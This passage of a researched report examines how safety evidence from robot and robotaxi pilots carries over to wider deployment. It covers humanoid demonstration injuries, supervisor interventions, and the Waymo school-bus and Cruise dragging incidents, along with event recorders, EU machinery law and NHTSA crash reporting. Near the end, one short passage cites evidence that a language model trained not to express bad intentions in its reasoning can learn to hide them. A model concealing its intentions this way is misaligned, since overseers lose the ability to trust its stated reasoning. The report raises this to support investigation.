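### Humanoids in front of an audience

Public demonstrations move humanoids into an open environment faster than any robotaxi company has moved its cars. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) describes a Unitree G1, a robot weighing about 70 pounds, that performed a spinning kick in China's Xinjiang region and struck a boy who was watching. He doubled over and collapsed but was not seriously injured. Engineers reportedly said the robot was working "as intended".

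If they were right, the software worked correctly, but the organisers let a child stand within reach of a kick. Successful kicks in rehearsal would have been irrelevant to that risk, however many there were, because no spectator was there to be hit. The record from a fenced warehouse pilot is similarly irrelevant to the risk of hitting bystanders once the operator takes the fence down.

*Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns*, an AI-written summary from the OECD, reports that a humanoid collided with an elderly spectator in Chengdu and injured them, and that an XPeng robot fell on stage in Shenzhen. Nobody has published how many such demonstrations take place, so these cases don't give an injury rate. They do show that a nearby crowd is a hazard to plan for. Organisers could have marked out a distance to keep spectators farther away than the robot could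 reach or fall.

### What the record owes to the supervisor

During a pilot, the people who watch the robots prevent some of the harm that the robots would otherwise cause. The safety record therefore belongs to robot and supervisor together. To estimate how the robots would do alone, the operator has to add back what the supervisors prevented:

unsupervised injury rate ≈ observed injury rate + intervention rate × share of interventions that prevented an injury

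Suppose that 2 of the example pilot's 40 interventions prevented an injury. Nobody was hurt in the pilot's 5,000 hours, but without supervisors there would have been 2 injuries, a rate of 4 per 10,000 hours. At that rate, the fleet of 1,000 robots would have 1,600 injuries a year. The estimate depends on only two events, so its 95% range is wide, from about 0.5 to 14 per 10,000 hours. Applying the rule of three to the pilot's zero injuries gives an upper bound of 6 per 10,000 hours, but that bound applies only while the supervisors stay.

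The number 2 is a judgement, because nobody can see what the robot would have done without the intervention. If a second reviewer decided that five of the interventions had prevented injuries, the estimate would rise to 10 per 10,000 hours.

Operators rarely remove all supervision at once. More often, they have each person watch more robots. If supervisors caught every dangerous situation in the pilot but only 90% of them in the large fleet, the injury rate would rise from zero to 0.4 per 10,000 hours, or 160 injuries a year. Supervisors' attention also tends to fall as robots improve, because someone who has to intervene once a month is less ready than someone who intervenes every day. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had a safety operator at the wheel, but investigators found that she had been looking at her phone.

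Waymo's driverless cars can also ask remote staff for advice in confusing situations, and the company addressed its problems in construction zones partly by making more of this help available. Its injury record therefore depends on the cars, the remote staff and the people who decide when the weather is too bad to drive. A company that licensed the software but had weaker human support should not expect the same results.

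### Tesla's robotaxis with and without monitors

Tesla's robotaxi service began with employees riding in the front seat as safety monitors. Tesla started removing them on 22 January 2026. Besides the 24 driverless crashes up to September, Motorhead counts 19 crashes with a monitor on board, two of which injured someone.

Outsiders lack a clear count of monitored miles, so they cannot reliably compare crash rates with and without monitors. Even with both rates, the comparison could mislead, because a sensible company removes monitors first on the routes where its cars do best. That would make driverless cars look safer than they are. The most helpful figure would be the number of crashes the monitors prevented before January.

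Tesla also has remote operators who can drive the cars, and Motorhead found five crashes that happened while one of them was driving. In four, Tesla reported that the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took over, so the intervention turned a harmless failure into a collision. The crashes appear minor from the published descriptions, but they suggest that a company should count what goes wrong during interventions as well as what interventions prevent.

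The reports are also easy to misread. Tesla recorded its automated system as "verified engaged" in all five cases. In two of them, it did not list a remote operator in the driver field, so only the written description shows that a person was driving. Motorhead found no crash with a remote driver in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company. Teoh and colleagues point out that the federal form doesn't distinguish driving a car remotely from advising it, which makes such comparisons harder.

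Tesla gives a much more favourable account of its record. It claimed "zero notable incidents" in July. It also says the driver-assistance software in its private cars has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers, according to Motorhead, who disputes the method behind the figure. Owners must supervise that software, so even if the figure is right, it describes the car and an attentive driver together and doesn't show how safe a robotaxi is with nobody in the front seat.

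Some unsafe behaviour doesn't appear in crash counts. On 9 October 2026 NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists an estimated 1,000 vehicles covered by the petition, three videos as evidence, and no crashes or injuries. Opening a review means only that the agency will decide whether to grant the petition. If the allegation is true, the risk would be highest for a few hours on school days, so a crash total drawn mostly from other streets and times would hardly reflect it.

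### When old evidence survives an update

Operators update their robots' software during and after a pilot. Evidence from before an update still holds for any part the update cannot affect, such as an independent halt function. If an update only keeps robots out of more places, like Waymo's flood restrictions, the earlier evidence also mostly holds for the places that remain.

For other updates, an operator can replay recorded encounters through the new software. If the new version would have done the same as the old one, the old outcome still counts. If it would have done something different, the recording cannot show how the people nearby would have reacted, so the operator needs new trials. Replaying 10,000 encounters might leave 20 that need new trials, which is manageable. But the recordings contain only situations that have already occurred.

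Waymo's school-bus fault shows how a seemingly unrelated software change can invalidate earlier safety evidence. American drivers must stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and it had long caused no known trouble at these stops. A release dated 20 August 2025 then changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which again gives Waymo's account, the software would now sometimes class a car that had stopped for a school bus as an obstruction, and the car would drive on while the arm was still out.

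By then the fleet had driven more than 100 million miles. If Waymo's explanation is right, those miles could not have revealed the fault, because it did not yet exist. The release reached most cars in mid-September, and Waymo traced the first known event to 22 September. By mid-November, police had issued 12 citations for the fault. At the fleet's pace of about 2 million miles a week, that is about one citation per 1.5 million miles, so a 50,000-mile road test of the new release would have had only about a 3% chance of producing one. Testing the cars on a track with a parked school bus and its stop arm out might have revealed the problem in an afternoon.

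Checking that the fix worked should have been easier. Driving 4.5 million miles without a citation would show, at 95% confidence, that citations had become rarer than one per 1.5 million miles. Waymo's cars cover that distance in just over two weeks of term time. Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November. A week later, the regulator wrote to the company about 19 illegal passings of school buses that Austin's school district had documented (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). According to The Robot Report, five of them happened after Waymo had assured the district that updates would solve the problem. Waymo said that the updates had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson (2025), in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*).

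In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after the fix. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* gives the number of vehicles as 2,895. The later incidents are good evidence that the fix was incomplete, but not that it failed. The fleet drove about 18 million miles with the fault before the fix, and around 200 million miles in the year after it. Even if the fix had prevented 90% of incidents per mile, slightly more than half of all incidents would still have come afterwards. To tell how much the fix helped, the regulator needs to know how many stopped buses the cars encountered in each period.

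Waymo's published injury record combines all its software releases. The company argues that splitting the miles by release would leave too few for each, and that most of the miles are recent anyway. Combining them is reasonable for judging the service's overall effect, but predicting how safe the next release will be requires treating releases as the two-level model treats sites. A long record with one release, like a long record at one site, does not show how much the next one could differ. Waymo uses a safety case and a separate set of tests to approve a release, rather than relying on the injury record.

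### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car was supposed to pull over after a side impact, so it moved off again with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at around 7 miles per hour. Teoh and colleagues conclude that the dragging probably made her injuries worse.

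California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, partly over what the company had told officials, and Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere. In November it recalled the software in 950 cars. In the recall report, Cruise estimated that, without a fix, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

Cruise's cars had driven roughly 5 million driverless miles by then. If the true rate of such collisions was one per 10 million miles, the fleet had a 39% chance of having at least one in that distance. If it was one per 100 million, the chance was 5%. Cruise was therefore somewhat unlucky to discover the fault when it did, and the people who approved its expansion could easily have seen a clean record instead. A pilot would have needed 30 million to 300 million miles for a 95% chance of revealing the fault. A pilot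 that drove only California's minimum of 50,000 test miles would have had at most a 0.5% chance.

The event didn't determine the rate either, because one occurrence in 5 million miles is compatible with anything from one per 0.9 million miles to one per 200 million. Cruise's estimate falls inside that range, but a single event can't confirm it. Even at Cruise's estimated rate, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's does, would have such a collision every 2.5 to 25 weeks.

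Cruise might have learned more from its minor crashes. Teoh and colleagues found 41 driverless Cruise crashes serious enough that a reasonable person might have reported them to the police. Cruise could have checked what each car did in the minute after the crash, and whether it had correctly identified what it hit and where. Engineers could also have placed a dummy in front of a car on a test track and checked whether the car drove off after hitting it. They could have thought to test whether a car can move with somebody underneath it without imagining that another driver would hit a pedestrian who was crossing the road and throw them into the car's path, though the test does look more obvious in hindsight.

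The remedy made the cars stay where they were after more kinds of collision. It did not change how they drove before an impact, so the 5 million miles remained as informative as before about how often they hit something. This is a fairly clear example of an update that leaves most of the old evidence valid. However, those miles provided almost no evidence about the new response, which had no record. Staying put can also be the wrong choice, for instance if a car is on fire or blocking an ambulance. Tests on a track could have covered such cases, but Cruise never got the chance to show the result at scale because General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

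### Forecasts before each expansion

People disagree about whether safety records carry over, in part because nobody has to commit to a prediction. Before each expansion, an operator could state how many injuries, interventions and new failure modes it expects at the new site or with the new software, with a range for each. An independent party would keep the forecast and compare it with the outcome.

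In its first million driverless miles, Waymo (2023) counted two collisions that people would normally report to the police. Taken as a forecast, that is 2 per million miles, with a 95% range of 0.24 to 7.2. Teoh and colleagues later found 1.28 per million over 50 million miles, using their own definition. That rate fell within the forecast's range, but the range was so wide that a rate almost twice that of human drivers would have too. A scorer should therefore reward narrow ranges as well as correct forecasts.

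Waymo could do much better with its current data. If a new city resembled its first five, 10 million miles there should produce between 2 and 12 injury crashes. Twenty such crashes over the same distance in its first city with a snowy winter would be strong evidence that the record does not carry over to snow. For the example pilot, a forecaster who thinks all warehouses are alike would predict 5.9 to 10.9 interventions per 1,000 hours at the next one, and a single site with a rate of 20 would prove that forecaster wrong. Ten expansions would make a demanding test, because if the forecaster's 95% ranges were accurate, three or more results would fall outside them only about 1% of the time.

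Forecasts would be just as useful before a company removes supervisors. Tesla could have used its monitors' interventions to predict how many crashes its cars would have without monitors. Comparing that prediction with the 24 driverless crashes up to September would have shown whether interventions are a good guide to crashes. Before Waymo's cars returned to motorways in June, the company could have stated how many times it expected them to enter closed lanes by November.

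Outsiders can score forecasts only if companies publish exposure, such as miles driven or hours worked, as well as incidents. Teoh and colleagues could compare only Waymo with human drivers, because no other company had released enough mileage data, and they had to sort 1,692 federal records by hand to find 977 separate incidents. Teoh told Carscoops (*Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin*, 2026) that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Warehouse operators could report exposure more easily, because they already log every robot's hours. GXO and Apptronik, for example, could publish a forecast for each new warehouse before the first humanoid arrives.

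## What should a pilot record?

Robots produce far more data than anybody can keep or read, so before the first shift an operator has to choose what to record. A good way to choose is to ask, for each possible record, which safety questions nobody could answer without it.

### The records and the questions they answer

Most operators log total hours, which aren't enough to predict how often robots will need intervention when the mix of work changes. Suppose the example pilot's robots spent 4,000 hours on dry crates, with 10 interventions, and 1,000 hours on wet ones, with 30. Overall, they needed 8 interventions per 1,000 hours. At a warehouse where they spent half their time on wet crates, they would need about 16, but calculating that requires the hours for each task. *Data Standards for Humanoid Robotics* (2026) treats the basic unit of robot data as an episode, in which one robot body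 acts in one scene on one task, with a record of its actions and an outcome. An operator that logs work this way can later add up exposure by whichever task or place matters.

For injuries, the most important exposure to record is time with people nearby. If the pilot's 30 entries into the work area lasted two minutes each, the robots spent one hour out of 5,000 with a person close by. By the rule of three, an injury-free hour is compatible with a true rate of up to three injuries per hour of human presence. An operator that knows only the total of 5,000 hours can't tell how weak its evidence is. People who study self-driving cars have a similar problem because mileage is missing from American federal crash data.

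The log should include a reason for each intervention, which the person who intervened can pick from a short list, such as protecting someone, protecting goods, freeing a stuck robot or acting out of caution. Without reasons, nobody can estimate how many injuries the supervisors prevented. The log should also show whether the robot still had power when someone reached in. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) cites a Finnish study of 25 severe accidents with robots and similar machines between 1989 and 2006. Only about 20% happened while the machine was running undisturbed, and many happened while people were troubleshooting. The sample is small, but it suggests that interventions deserve as much attention as normal operation.

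The operator should define a near miss before the pilot starts. The definition could cover any moment when a moving part comes within 50 centimetres of a person, or crosses a spot that a person left less than a second earlier. If each shift leader uses a different definition, nobody can tell whether a fall in recorded near misses means safer robots or less reporting.

A pilot should record the dates of software updates, repairs and part replacements, so that readers can tell which hours apply to the current robots. If the operator updated the person detector halfway through the example pilot, only the last 2,500 hours apply directly to the new version. The upper bound on the injury rate then doubles, from one per 1,670 hours to one per 830 hours.

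An investigator needs separate logs of what the sensors detected, how the software interpreted it, what the software commanded and what the safety function did to find the cause of an event. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, use the Cruise collision as an example of an early error that spreads through later stages. A log of only that car's movements would show an ordinary manoeuvre. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) recommends logging all data from a run because supervising a robot is stressful and failures can happen very fast.

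The logs should also continue after the event. The Cruise car dragged the woman after the initial impact. Liang and colleagues note that a robot that stops suddenly can startle passers-by into dodging it.

### One near miss in full

Suppose the example pilot's log contains this report: "Day 31, aisle 14. Picker came close to robot 6. Robot stopped, nobody hurt." A complete record of the same event might look like this.

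| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Near miss: a moving crate came within 50 cm of a person |
| Place and time | Aisle 14, day 31, 14:12 |
| Robot and exposure | Robot 6, after 306 hours of work |
| Task | Lifting a crate from a trolley onto a shelf |
| Versions | Person detector 4.2, installed on day 26; original cameras and brakes |
| Fixed camera, 14:12:07.0 | A picker carrying a large box walks out from behind a pallet, 3 m from the robot, at 1.6 m per second |
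| Robot's camera, 14:12:07.0 | The picker is in view, but the box hides her torso |
| Person detector, 14:12:07.9 | First detection, at 1.6 m |
| Safety controller, 14:12:08.0 | Sends the halt command |
| Fixed camera, 14:12:08.2 | The picker stops, 1.1 m from the robot |
| Arm sensors, 14:12:08.8 | The arm is at a standstill, with the crate 40 cm from the picker |
| Afterwards | The picker steps back; the shift leader restarts the robot after two minutes |
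| Picker's account | She stopped because she saw the arm moving |

The full record shows that the robot took 1.8 seconds to stop after the picker came within three metres, although its specification allowed 1.5. Someone who read only the short report would probably conclude that the halt function had worked. The detector caused the delay by taking 0.9 seconds to recognise a person in plain view. The brakes were not at fault, because the arm stopped 0.8 seconds after the command. The picker prevented an injury by stopping. If she had kept walking, she would have been about 10 centimetres from the robot when the arm stopped, and the crate would have hit her.

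The version entry suggests that the detector update may be the cause. An investigator could check by running the previous version, 4.1, on the same images. If 4.1 recognised her after 0.3 seconds, the update is the likely cause, and the operator could go back to 4.1 while engineers test both versions on people carrying boxes. This comparison is reliable because the robot would have moved in the same way until one of the detectors reacted.

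### Event recorders for aircraft, cars and robots

Large aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958, and modern recorders track more than 1,000 quantities. Cars have event data recorders. The engineering association IEEE published a standard for them in 2004 and revised it in 2021. Winfield and colleagues write that a flight recorder typically keeps the last 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's may keep as little as 30 seconds.

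In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a robot equivalent of the flight recorder. They called it an "ethical black box" because they thought it would be unethical to deploy a robot without one. The draft standard *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a system that securely records time-stamped operating data from a robot designed to interact with people. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour. When the memory is full, new records replace the oldest. Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) reports that the project had built and tested several model recorders, including one for the small e-puck robot.

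The draft requires each operating record to include the robot's own clock time, but makes sensor readings, motor commands, the software's decisions and the robot's version number optional. That flexibility suits a first draft meant for many kinds of robot, but a recorder could comply and still be useless for investigating the near miss in aisle 14. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) had already raised the questions of what such a recorder should store, how often, over what period and with what privacy protection, but the draft leaves most of these decisions to the manufacturer.

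The clock requirement matters because a one-second error in the fixed camera's clock could make the detector's 0.9-second delay in aisle 14 seem to disappear or double.

The robot should keep at least a full shift of recordings. A car's recorder can save the last 30 seconds when it senses a crash, but a near miss may not trigger the robot's recorder, and a worker might not report it until an hour later. At half a megabyte per second, including compressed images, a ten-hour shift takes 18 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card.

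Even a perfect recorder would miss some causes. In a fictional case from Winfield and colleagues, a care robot fails to call for help when a woman falls at home. Its log contains faulty sensor data and repeated connection failures, but no record of the fall. Investigators learn from the cleaner that she regularly wiped the robot with disinfectant, which had almost certainly damaged its sensors. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (2024), Winfield, Webb and colleagues staged a mock accident in which volunteer investigators similarly combined witness interviews with data from the black box.

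### What European law will require

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will require manufacturers to design control systems that can keep a "tracing log of the data generated in relation to an intervention". The log must also cover versions of safety software uploaded after the machine goes on the market or into service, and must be available for five years after each upload. "Intervention" probably means a change to the machine, because another clause requires machines to collect evidence of a "legitimate or illegitimate intervention" in their software. If so, the log need not include a worker freeing a stuck robot.

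The regulation has a stricter duty for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can work at varying levels of autonomy. They must be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of software that performs a safety function, and those data must be kept for a year. The duty could cover the late detection in aisle 14. But the regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the duty applies to a robot whose model learned everything before delivery.

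Both logs exist "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine when a national authority makes a reasoned request. These clauses therefore give no access to an injured worker, a safety representative or a researcher. An operator that wants to learn from its own pilot should negotiate a contract with the manufacturer that gives it access to the data.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) explains that Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, in enough detail to reconstruct how they functioned. But most of the Act, including Article 12, no longer applies directly to machinery under an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Commission must instead add equivalent rules on logging, monitoring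 and incident reporting to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Trade unionists object to this arrangement. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. The example is a good argument for event logs. Their complaint about a two-year gap is weaker, because the same amendment also postponed the Act's record-keeping rules until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that it still covers directly. They raise a more serious risk, which is that the replacement rules could be weaker than the originals.

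### Replaying an intervention

Engineers can estimate what a robot would have done without an intervention by replaying the event in a simulator. They rebuild the scene from the log and check that the simulated robot moves as the real one did up to the intervention. Then they leave the intervention out and let the robot's software continue. They don't know exactly how the people nearby would have moved or how much grip the floor had, so they run the simulation many times with different plausible assumptions about both and count how often somebody gets hurt.

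Suppose a supervisor pressed the stop button as a robot lowered a crate towards a worker who was crouching with his back to it. Engineers then replay the incident 1,000 times without the stop. If they assume the worker would have stayed where he was, the crate hits him in 620 replays. If they assume he would have stood up and walked off within a second or two, it hits him in 80. More replays would make both figures more precise but would not show which assumption is right, so the engineers should report the chance of a collision as a range of 8% to 62%.

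Adding up these probabilities is better than sorting interventions into those that prevented an injury and those that did not. If the example pilot's 40 interventions prevented between 0.6 and 3.4 injuries in total, then without supervisors the robots would have caused 1.2 to 6.8 injuries per 10,000 hours. For the fleet of 1,000, that is about 480 to 2,700 injuries a year, and the range would be wider if it allowed for the small number of events. Replay can help identify the most worrying interventions in a small pilot, but the resulting estimate of unsupervised risk will still be imprecise.

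Engineers can test the simulator on encounters in which nobody intervened, because they know how those ended. If it predicts contact in 10 of 100 encounters that ended without contact, it overestimates the danger. Checking whether it underestimates the danger is harder, because a pilot has few real injuries to compare with. Staged collisions with a dummy can supply some of the missing cases.

Accident investigators also use counterfactuals without a simulator. Winfield and colleagues recommend why-because analysis, in which investigators check whether the outcome would have occurred without each suspected cause. Testing causes one at a time can mislead, as Rose's case shows. Undamaged sensors alone would not have brought help, because the alarm also depended on the failing connection. An investigator might then wrongly conclude that the sensor damage didn't matter, so replays should also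 remove suspected causes together.

### Designing the pilot to collect better data

The choice of sites also affects what data a pilot collects. Two robots at each of five sites are more likely than ten at one site to reveal hazards that exist only in some buildings, and they provide the comparison between sites that the two-level model needs. If one warehouse in three has glass partitions that the robots can't detect, there is a 33% chance that a single site has them and an 87% chance that at least one of five sites does.

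Spreading the robots across five sites requires five sets of supervisors and cameras. Two robots at one site also can't create the kind of traffic jam that Coco's robots caused in Chicago. A reasonable compromise is to run two robots at each site for eight weeks, then bring all ten together for the last two weeks. The operator should also swap some robots between sites halfway through. If the same two robots always work in one building and fail often, nobody can tell whether the robots or the building caused the failures.

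The operator can stage situations that rarely occur on their own. If each robot meets a dummy on a trolley once per shift, the example pilot gains 500 staged entries. If the robots halt for all of them, the upper bound on the chance of missing such a dummy is 0.6%, compared with 9.5% from the 30 real entries alone. Varying the dummy's posture, clothing and load might have exposed the problem with large boxes before the picker encountered it. The operator must label these entries as staged in the log, or they will inflate the count of people who walk in.

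Before the pilot starts, the operator should also decide when to pause it. An injury or a failure to halt should pause it at once. Suppose the operator would accept one near miss per 1,000 hours, or about five in the whole pilot, and decides to pause at the tenth. The chance of a needless pause is only 3% if near misses occur at the accepted rate, and the chance of a pause before the pilot ends is 93% if they occur three times as often. The final report should include all hours and events from before any pause.

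The operator should also write down the criteria for expansion before reading the log. Suppose the limit is 10 interventions per 1,000 hours. The example pilot averaged 8, with an upper bound of 10.4, so it passes only if the limit applies to the average. An operator that decides after reading the log will be tempted to choose the average. The operator could also require a known cause for every near miss and set a limit on how often new kinds of trouble appear. In the example pilot, about 30% of further interventions would be of a new kind, which is a good reason to expand slowly.

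### Cost, privacy, secrecy and unread data

Storage is cheap. Keeping everything from the example pilot at half a megabyte per second would take 9 terabytes. Saving only the minute before and after each intervention, near miss and entry would take under 5 gigabytes. Staff time costs more, but the records would take only about 24 hours over the ten weeks, at ten minutes a day for exposure, five minutes per intervention and half a working day per near miss. Extra sites cost far more than paperwork, and a small operator may reasonably decide it can afford only two.

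Privacy is a more serious objection. Cameras that record robots also record workers, and an employer could use the footage to check who works slowly. People recorded on a pavement may not know that a pilot is under way. Perlo and colleagues want standards to require black boxes that record the minutes before an adverse event, but acknowledge that these would give data thieves another target.

Operators can reduce the problem by deleting footage of uneventful work after each shift, restricting access to the rest and agreeing with staff that nobody will use it for discipline. Blurring everybody immediately would go too far, because it could destroy evidence. An investigator needs the original images to find out why the detector missed the picker in aisle 14. The operator could encrypt the originals, delete them when the investigation ends and keep only a blurred version.

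Manufacturers may worry that detailed logs reveal trade secrets. The European Union's Machinery Regulation protects such secrets "unless disclosure is in the public interest". Most of the record for aisle 14 describes behaviour that anyone in the aisle could have seen. For the rest, the manufacturer could run the old and new detectors on the recorded images under an investigator's supervision, without handing over either model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement for software agents, in which the incident report includes some information and developers keep more sensitive material for investigators who request it.

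Robots controlled by language models can also log the models' written reasoning, which may help investigators. But Ezell and colleagues cite evidence that training a model not to express bad intentions in its reasoning can teach it to hide them. Investigators should therefore check the reasoning against the commands and movements.

A log is nearly worthless if nobody reads it. bidt's *responsible robotics what could possibly go wrong* says that a black box becomes a safety mechanism only within a process of human investigation. The operator should make one person responsible for reviewing new events every week. Each month, that person could also pick an ordinary moment at random and try to reconstruct it from the log, which would expose missing data or mismatched clocks before an investigation depends on the log.

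### A minimum record for a small operator

| Record | Smallest useful version | When to complete it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | One page with the operating domain, planned hours, near-miss definition and rules for pausing and expanding | Before the first shift |
| Exposure | Hours per robot by place and task, and minutes with a person in the work area according to an independent sensor | Daily |
| Versions | Date and time of every software update, repair and replaced part | At each change |
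| Interventions | Robot, time, reason, whether the robot had power, and what the person thinks would have happened otherwise | Before the shift ends |
| Near misses and incidents | The same details, plus the closest distance or the harm done, and witnesses' accounts | The same day |
| Event logs | Sensor data, decisions, commands, safety-function signals and fixed-camera footage from one minute before to one minute after, with matched clocks | Saved automatically, or by staff before the end of the shift |

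An operator that can't manage all of this should write the plan, then prioritize recording exposure and versions. A witness can still describe a near miss a week later, but nobody will remember how many hours each robot spent handling wet crates.

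## Should incident reports be mandatory and public, or confidential?

A detailed log helps the operator that keeps it, but other operators learn from it only if someone shares it. Companies have good reasons not to, since a report of an injury can lead to a lawsuit or a suspended permit. Some safety advocates therefore want the law to require companies to report incidents publicly. Others want people to be able to report in confidence, because they think people hide their most useful information when they fear punishment.

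One argument for mandatory reporting is that pedestrians bear some of the risk but can't inspect a company's logs, and companies are selective about what they volunteer. When Tesla announced "zero notable incidents", its robotaxis had already been in at least six driverless crashes, which outsiders know only because Tesla had to report them. Making the reports public also lets outsiders look for things a regulator may miss. Motorhead used the public reports to find five crashes in which a remote operator was driving a Tesla.

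The case for confidentiality is strongest for near misses. A crash leaves damage and often witnesses, so a company that hides one may be caught. But if a robot's arm swings through a space a worker has just left, perhaps only the worker knows. If she stepped past a barrier to free a jam, she has a reason to keep quiet, and a legal duty to report would be almost impossible to enforce. Mandatory reports also tend to be guarded. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* estimates that a crash report takes a company two hours to prepare, including 20 minutes of a lawyer's time.

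### The American order on automated vehicles

The best-developed mandatory reporting system is the Standing General Order, which NHTSA first issued in 2021. It applies to the companies it names, currently 106. It covers automated driving systems, such as Waymo's, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises. A crash may have to be reported if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

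NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025. Companies must report a crash within five days of learning of it if anyone died or went to hospital, if a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or if an air bag deployed. For automated driving systems, the same deadline applies if a vehicle had to be towed. Companies can be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

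Lesser crashes must be reported only if they involve an automated driving system, and the report is due by the 15th of the following month. A report is required if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, if the automated car hit something, or if it was the only vehicle involved. If another driver runs into a robotaxi at a red light and only scratches its bumper, the crash therefore no longer appears in the data.

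Under the previous version, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA concluded that this forced them to keep staff on call at weekends, while its own follow-up often began several days later. Companies also no longer have to file a "nil report" in months without a reportable crash. This saves paperwork, but when a company files nothing, readers can't tell whether it had no crashes, did no driving or failed to report.

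According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the Level 2 reports filed under the order have informed numerous investigations. Reports filed under the order also supplied data for the insurers' study that compared Waymo with human drivers.

### The dispute over mileage

American agencies need approval from the White House's budget office to collect information from companies. The approval for this order dated from March 2023 and lasted three years. NHTSA received 14 comments on renewing the approval. In May 2026 the agency decided to keep the order unchanged and asked the budget office for another three years. Companies have continued to report since then. For example, the pothole crash in Dallas that The Machine Record lists happened in September and comes from one of these reports.

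The biggest gap in the data is exposure. On the page where it publishes the reports, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA warns that companies don't have to disclose how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counts 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, a new high. Without mileage, nobody outside the company can tell whether the system became more dangerous or drivers used it more.

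IIHS (2026), the insurers' research institute, asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage by location. Its letter also shows how hard the current data are to use. The institute excluded a quarter of the separate incidents it examined because they happened off public roads, involved manual driving or weren't crashes at all. It judged 78% of the rest too minor for a human driver to have reported to the police. That left about one incident in six to compare with human drivers' crashes.

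NHTSA refused to add mileage to the reporting requirements. It described the order as an early-warning system for defects, not a scorecard for comparing technologies, and said it could ask for mileage during an investigation. That description is fair, but an early-warning system works better when its users can tell whether reported crashes rose because vehicles crashed more often per mile or because they drove more miles.

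Companies that run automated fleets could also report their mileage with little extra work. NHTSA expects 67 such companies to report each year. If each spent two hours a month on a mileage return, that would add about 1,600 hours, or 8%, to the 19,208 hours that NHTSA expects the whole system to take. A monthly return would also replace the nil report, because a company that listed 400,000 miles and no crashes would have made a claim that others could check. Carmakers would find it harder to supply mileage for driver assistance in private cars, because not all of those cars send usage data back.

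The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' trade association, asked NHTSA to drop Level 2 systems from the order, exclude minor property damage, allow five business days for reports instead of five calendar days, and cut the 30-second window to five seconds. It would support national data collection if states and cities could not add their own reporting rules.

The association argues that NHTSA underestimates the burden, because carmakers must check every crash they hear about to find the few that qualify. It cites about 18,000 crash claims and notices a year under a separate reporting rule. Even if checking each one took two hours, the labour would cost about $4.5 million a year at NHTSA's hourly rate, or 29 cents for each new vehicle sold. The burden will grow as more cars have these systems, but it seems unlikely to be a serious obstacle for the industry.

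The five-second window would also miss important crashes. At 65 miles per hour, a car covers about 145 metres in five seconds and 870 metres in 30. If a driver-assistance system disengaged seven seconds before a crash and the driver was slow to react, the shorter window would exclude it. NHTSA kept the 30-second window to allow for this handover and for drivers who are confused about whether the system is on.

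State officials objected to the narrower reporting of minor crashes. AAMVA's *Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators* (2026) argues that patterns of low-speed failures can be early signs of a systematic defect, even when another vehicle hit the automated car. The association is wrong that minor crashes must now always cause over $1,000 of damage to be reportable, but its point still applies when someone else hits an automated car. In NHTSA's experience, such "fender benders" rarely lead to anything it can act on. Both could be right, since most minor crashes reveal little about serious harm, but a car's failure to detect an approaching vehicle might reveal a lot. A short form for minor crashes, as the insurers' institute suggests, would be a sensible compromise.

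NHTSA also declined to require reports of near misses, again because of the burden. But it plans two more sets of rules. One would make the order a permanent regulation. The other would include metrics "to predict and to track safety outcomes" for automated driving, according to the Office of Management and Budget.

### Redacted narratives and unreported crashes

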